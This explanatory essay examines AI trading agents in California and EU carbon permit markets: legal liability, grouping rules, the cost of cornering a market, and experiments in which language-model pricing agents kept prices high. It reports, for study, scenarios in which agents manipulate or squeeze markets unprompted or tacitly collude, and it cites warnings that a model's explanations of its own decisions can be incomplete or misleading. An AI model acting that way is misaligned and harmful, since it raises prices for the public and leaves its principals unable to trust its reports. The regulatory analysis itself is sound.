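If a company uses an AI agent to trade permits, the company and the people who sign for it are legally responsible. Whatever a representative submits to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) binds the owner of the permits, even if the two had privately agreed otherwise. The representative must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have personally examined the information. Approving an AI system's submissions without reading them would therefore be a serious legal risk.

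Users also may not share their login details with anyone. The rule seems to be written for accounts operated by a person, but it doesn't specify how much of the work that person can leave to software.

Responsibility is harder to assign if an agent manipulates the market without being told to. EU law defines manipulation mainly by the effect of a trader's conduct, so a regulator could probably act against a company whose agent had cornered the market even if nobody there had planned it. A traditional American manipulation case requires specific intent. If managers told an agent only to make as much money as possible and it worked out a squeeze by itself, prosecutors would have to show that the managers intended the result. The broader rule against deception would not apply if the agent had deceived nobody.

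The agent's own records might not show what it intended. In the BP case, investigators had recordings of traders discussing their plans. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) warn in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that a language model's explanation of its decisions can be incomplete or misleading. They also cite research in which models kept prices high, possibly without any plan to do so appearing in their instructions or written reasoning.

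### One system behind many firms

If a single AI system advised twenty investors in California's market and CARB counted them separately, together they could own twenty times as much as a single buyer.

One of CARB's grouping rules applies when firms share an individual who knows their market positions. "Individual" ordinarily means a human being, and a US appeals court read the word that way in 2022 when it ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that an AI system cannot be the inventor on a patent. That case concerned patent law, so it doesn't decide how a court would read California's rule, but it suggests that the rule might not apply directly to software.

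The rule could still apply to the people who run the system, such as an employee of its supplier who can see several clients' positions. Unlike that rule, the rule on shared commodity trading advisers covers companies as well as people, but only if they are registered as advisers.

The ban on holding permits for somebody else might also apply. A supplier that kept control of an AI system and let it trade for clients would seem to fall under the ban. The case where each client formally keeps the final say is less clear.

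The rules cover many of the likely arrangements, but only because a person or company is usually behind the software. CARB could remove the uncertainty by grouping firms that share a decision-making system. It would have to define sharing carefully, since hundreds of firms may use the same language model to write emails. A sensible test would be whether one system has access to several firms' positions or can direct their trades.

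Even that test would miss firms that use separate copies of the same model. The copies might reach similar decisions without exchanging any information. California's grouping rules cover ownership, control and knowledge, but not similar decision-making.

The EU has no holding limit, so it doesn't need grouping rules of this kind. Its manipulation law covers traders who secure a dominant position together, but a regulator would have to show that they acted together.

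### What it would cost

According to ESMA, the EU market had 1,023 million surplus permits in 2025, and the average price was €74. Buying them all at that price would cost about €76 billion. The table compares this with the cost of a full holding in the joint market of California and Québec, and of all the permits RECLAIM issued for compliance year 2000. The California prices come from a comment CARB published.

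| Purchase | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire EU surplus | 1,023 million permits | €74 | €76 billion |
| One holder's 2026 limit in California and Québec, at the first reserve price | 9.45 million permits | $65 | $614 million |
| The same, at the price ceiling | 9.45 million permits | $103 | $974 million |
| All RECLAIM permits for 2000, at the 1999 price | 17,197 tons | $4,500 | $77 million |
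| The same, at the 2000 price | 17,197 tons | $42,200 | $726 million |

Amazon now invests more than €76 billion a year, mostly in data centres. A very large technology company could therefore raise the money to buy a billion carbon permits, though its shareholders might question the purchase.

The true figure would be higher, because the buyer's own demand would raise the price. The price rose while funds were buying futures in late 2025, and this buyer would want about ten times as many permits as they did. If it paid an average of €148, it would spend about €151 billion.

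The buyer would also need time. The EU auctioned 589 million permits in 2025, and at that rate even a bidder that won every auction would need about 21 months to collect 1,023 million. It could also buy from other owners, but they would soon notice and raise their prices.

But the buyer might not need the whole surplus. If owners refused to sell 900 million permits, as in the earlier example, the other 120 million or so would cost only about €9 billion at the 2025 price. Nobody knows how many permits owners would refuse to sell, so the cost of becoming pivotal in the EU is very uncertain.

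The buyer would not lose all of the money, because it could resell the permits. At 4% interest, financing a €76 billion holding would cost about €3 billion a year. The larger risk is a fall in the permit price. A 29% drop, like the one between January and March 2026, would reduce the holding's value by €22 billion.

In California, money is much less of an obstacle. The most current permits one investor can legally hold would cost less than $1 billion, even at the ceiling price, but they make up only 3.1% of the year's combined budget of 303 million permits. Any attempt to control the market would therefore have to involve many holders.

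Control might be much cheaper in a small market with no holding limit, such as RECLAIM. In 1999 a buyer could in theory have acquired all of the next year's supply for about $77 million if its purchases had not raised the price, though in such a thin market they certainly would have.

### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Several companies might also push up the permit price without any of them becoming dominant, if their AI agents learned not to undercut one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US Justice Department official has warned of "fully automated cartels". Competition law mainly prohibits agreements between firms, so it would be difficult to apply without one.

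Economists have long known how sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other. Suppose that two sellers each earn *π_c* per period while both charge a high price, and *π\** while they compete. A seller that suddenly undercuts the other earns *π_d* for one period, after which both compete forever. If a seller values a euro of next period's profit at *δ* euros today, it does better to keep the price high as long as

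*δ ≥ (π_d − π_c)/(π_d − π\*)*

For example, if the three profits are 10 for a high price, 6 for competition and 14 for undercutting, *δ* must be at least 0.5. Sellers have to care enough about future profits. They also have to notice when a rival undercuts them, or the threat of a price war won't deter anyone.

Early experiments used Q-learning, in which an algorithm estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. Some of these algorithms learned to keep prices high. However, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they often need a lot of training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models are more plausible as real pricing agents because they can work in many settings from written instructions.

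In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, agents built on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 sold competing products. In each period, an agent saw its own price, sales and profit but not the formula for demand. The experimenters made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and varied how much of its rivals' past prices it could see.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
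|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Language model against a Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Language model against one that is still learning | 8% |
| Larger model against a smaller one | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
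| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile because firms in real markets differ in patience, data and software. They say that Q-learning rivals disrupt it entirely, but customers would still pay 8% more in that case, slightly above the 7% they class as medium collusion. Their judgement depends partly on whether the agents settle on a stable price, but customers would pay the extra 8% whether or not they did.

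Bichler and colleagues studied a market in which competition should be stronger. All customers buy from the cheapest seller, so a seller that slightly undercuts its rival wins the whole market, and the price should fall almost to cost. Most ordinary learning algorithms do reach that price, though algorithms that learn only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods.

They then tested two types of language-model agent in this market. One type set a price every period after seeing the full price history, including its rival's prices. The other saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 periods, it chose the probabilities from which the computer drew its prices.

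When two agents of the first type competed, prices stayed high and consumers received 15% of the gains from trade. With the second type, consumers received 95%. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling the high prices "collusion" because the word has a legal meaning.

To find out which difference mattered, they changed the features separately in a market with gentler competition. It made little difference whether the agent chose a single price or a set of probabilities. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, cut the price increase roughly in half. They ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

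Hiding prices did not always restore competition. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It then mostly priced just below its rival and took 71% of the profit in the last 100 periods. In another run, four agents that could see all the prices settled at the maximum price. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that collusion weakened with four sellers and failed with five.

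### Would agents do the same with permits?

The sellers in these experiments could supply as much as customers wanted, and a formula simulated the customers, so no buyer could store goods or complain to a regulator. In a permit market, by contrast, everyone draws on a fixed stock of permits that they can save for later, and the same company may buy one month and sell the next.

The agents also had much more information about their rivals than most permit traders do, and in both studies prices fell when they had less. Bids at permit auctions are confidential, and a firm's holdings usually are too. A system that advised several traders could supply the missing information, which is a good reason to regulate shared advisers. Keppo and colleagues connect their result to the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, because that case also concerned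 the sharing of competitors' data.

Agents need to interact repeatedly to learn how others respond. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, two agents took about 45 periods to settle near the maximum price. The EU held 213 auctions in 2025, so 45 auctions would take about two and a half months. California holds one every quarter, so 45 would take more than eleven years. An agent could learn faster from private trades or futures, or start with a strategy it had learned elsewhere.

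An average EU auction has 24 participants, far more than the number of sellers in any of the experiments. But ten bidders buy almost 90% of the permits over the year, and the experiments don't show whether an auction with ten large bidders and some small ones would work like one with many bidders or one with few. If agents that bid for polluters did learn to cooperate, they would try to keep the auction price low, at the public's expense.

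Some evidence comes from real markets, though it doesn't cover permits or language models. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors used them. More recently, Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small shop, and Delta Air Lines announced that it was using generative AI to set some domestic fares. Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent to have produced much public data.

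The experiments show a possibility that permit market regulators should watch for, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much prices would rise. They also show that the same model can behave very differently depending on what information it receives, so a regulator would have to examine the whole trading system as well as the model's instructions.

### What greater capability would change

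A capable agent could predict emissions more accurately. In their simulations of withholding, Borenstein and colleagues assumed that the firm already knew how many permits the market would need, and accurate predictions would bring an agent closer to that knowledge. But polluters and regulators could use similar forecasts, and a polluter that saw a shortage coming would buy permits early or cut its emissions.

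Speed would matter less. An agent might react to policy news in the futures market before anyone else, but cornering the market depends on a surrender deadline that everyone knows months in advance. Buying quickly also raises the price the agent pays.

AI could make the most difference in coordination between firms. A system that traded for both firms in Borenstein and colleagues' example would automatically have data on the permits each had locked away, and it could do the same for fifty firms without any meetings or phone calls.

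However, a more sophisticated agent can still earn less than a simpler one. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a simple algorithm called coin betting priced just below the language model's high price and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped holding its price up and the market price collapsed. An agent that held permits back to raise their price would face the same risk, because other owners could sell theirs while it waited.

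An AI agent's intelligence wouldn't raise its holding limit, though CARB would still have to identify correctly who belongs to which group. Its forecasting wouldn't weaken California's price ceiling either, because polluters short of allowances could still buy them from CARB at $103.

Governments can also change the law by issuing more permits or limiting how many one buyer may own. An agent might predict such a change and sell before it happens, and its owner could lobby against it. But the EU's recent deal on its reserve took seven months, and a squeeze could be over in weeks. California's ceiling is better protection against a fast-moving agent because it is already in place.
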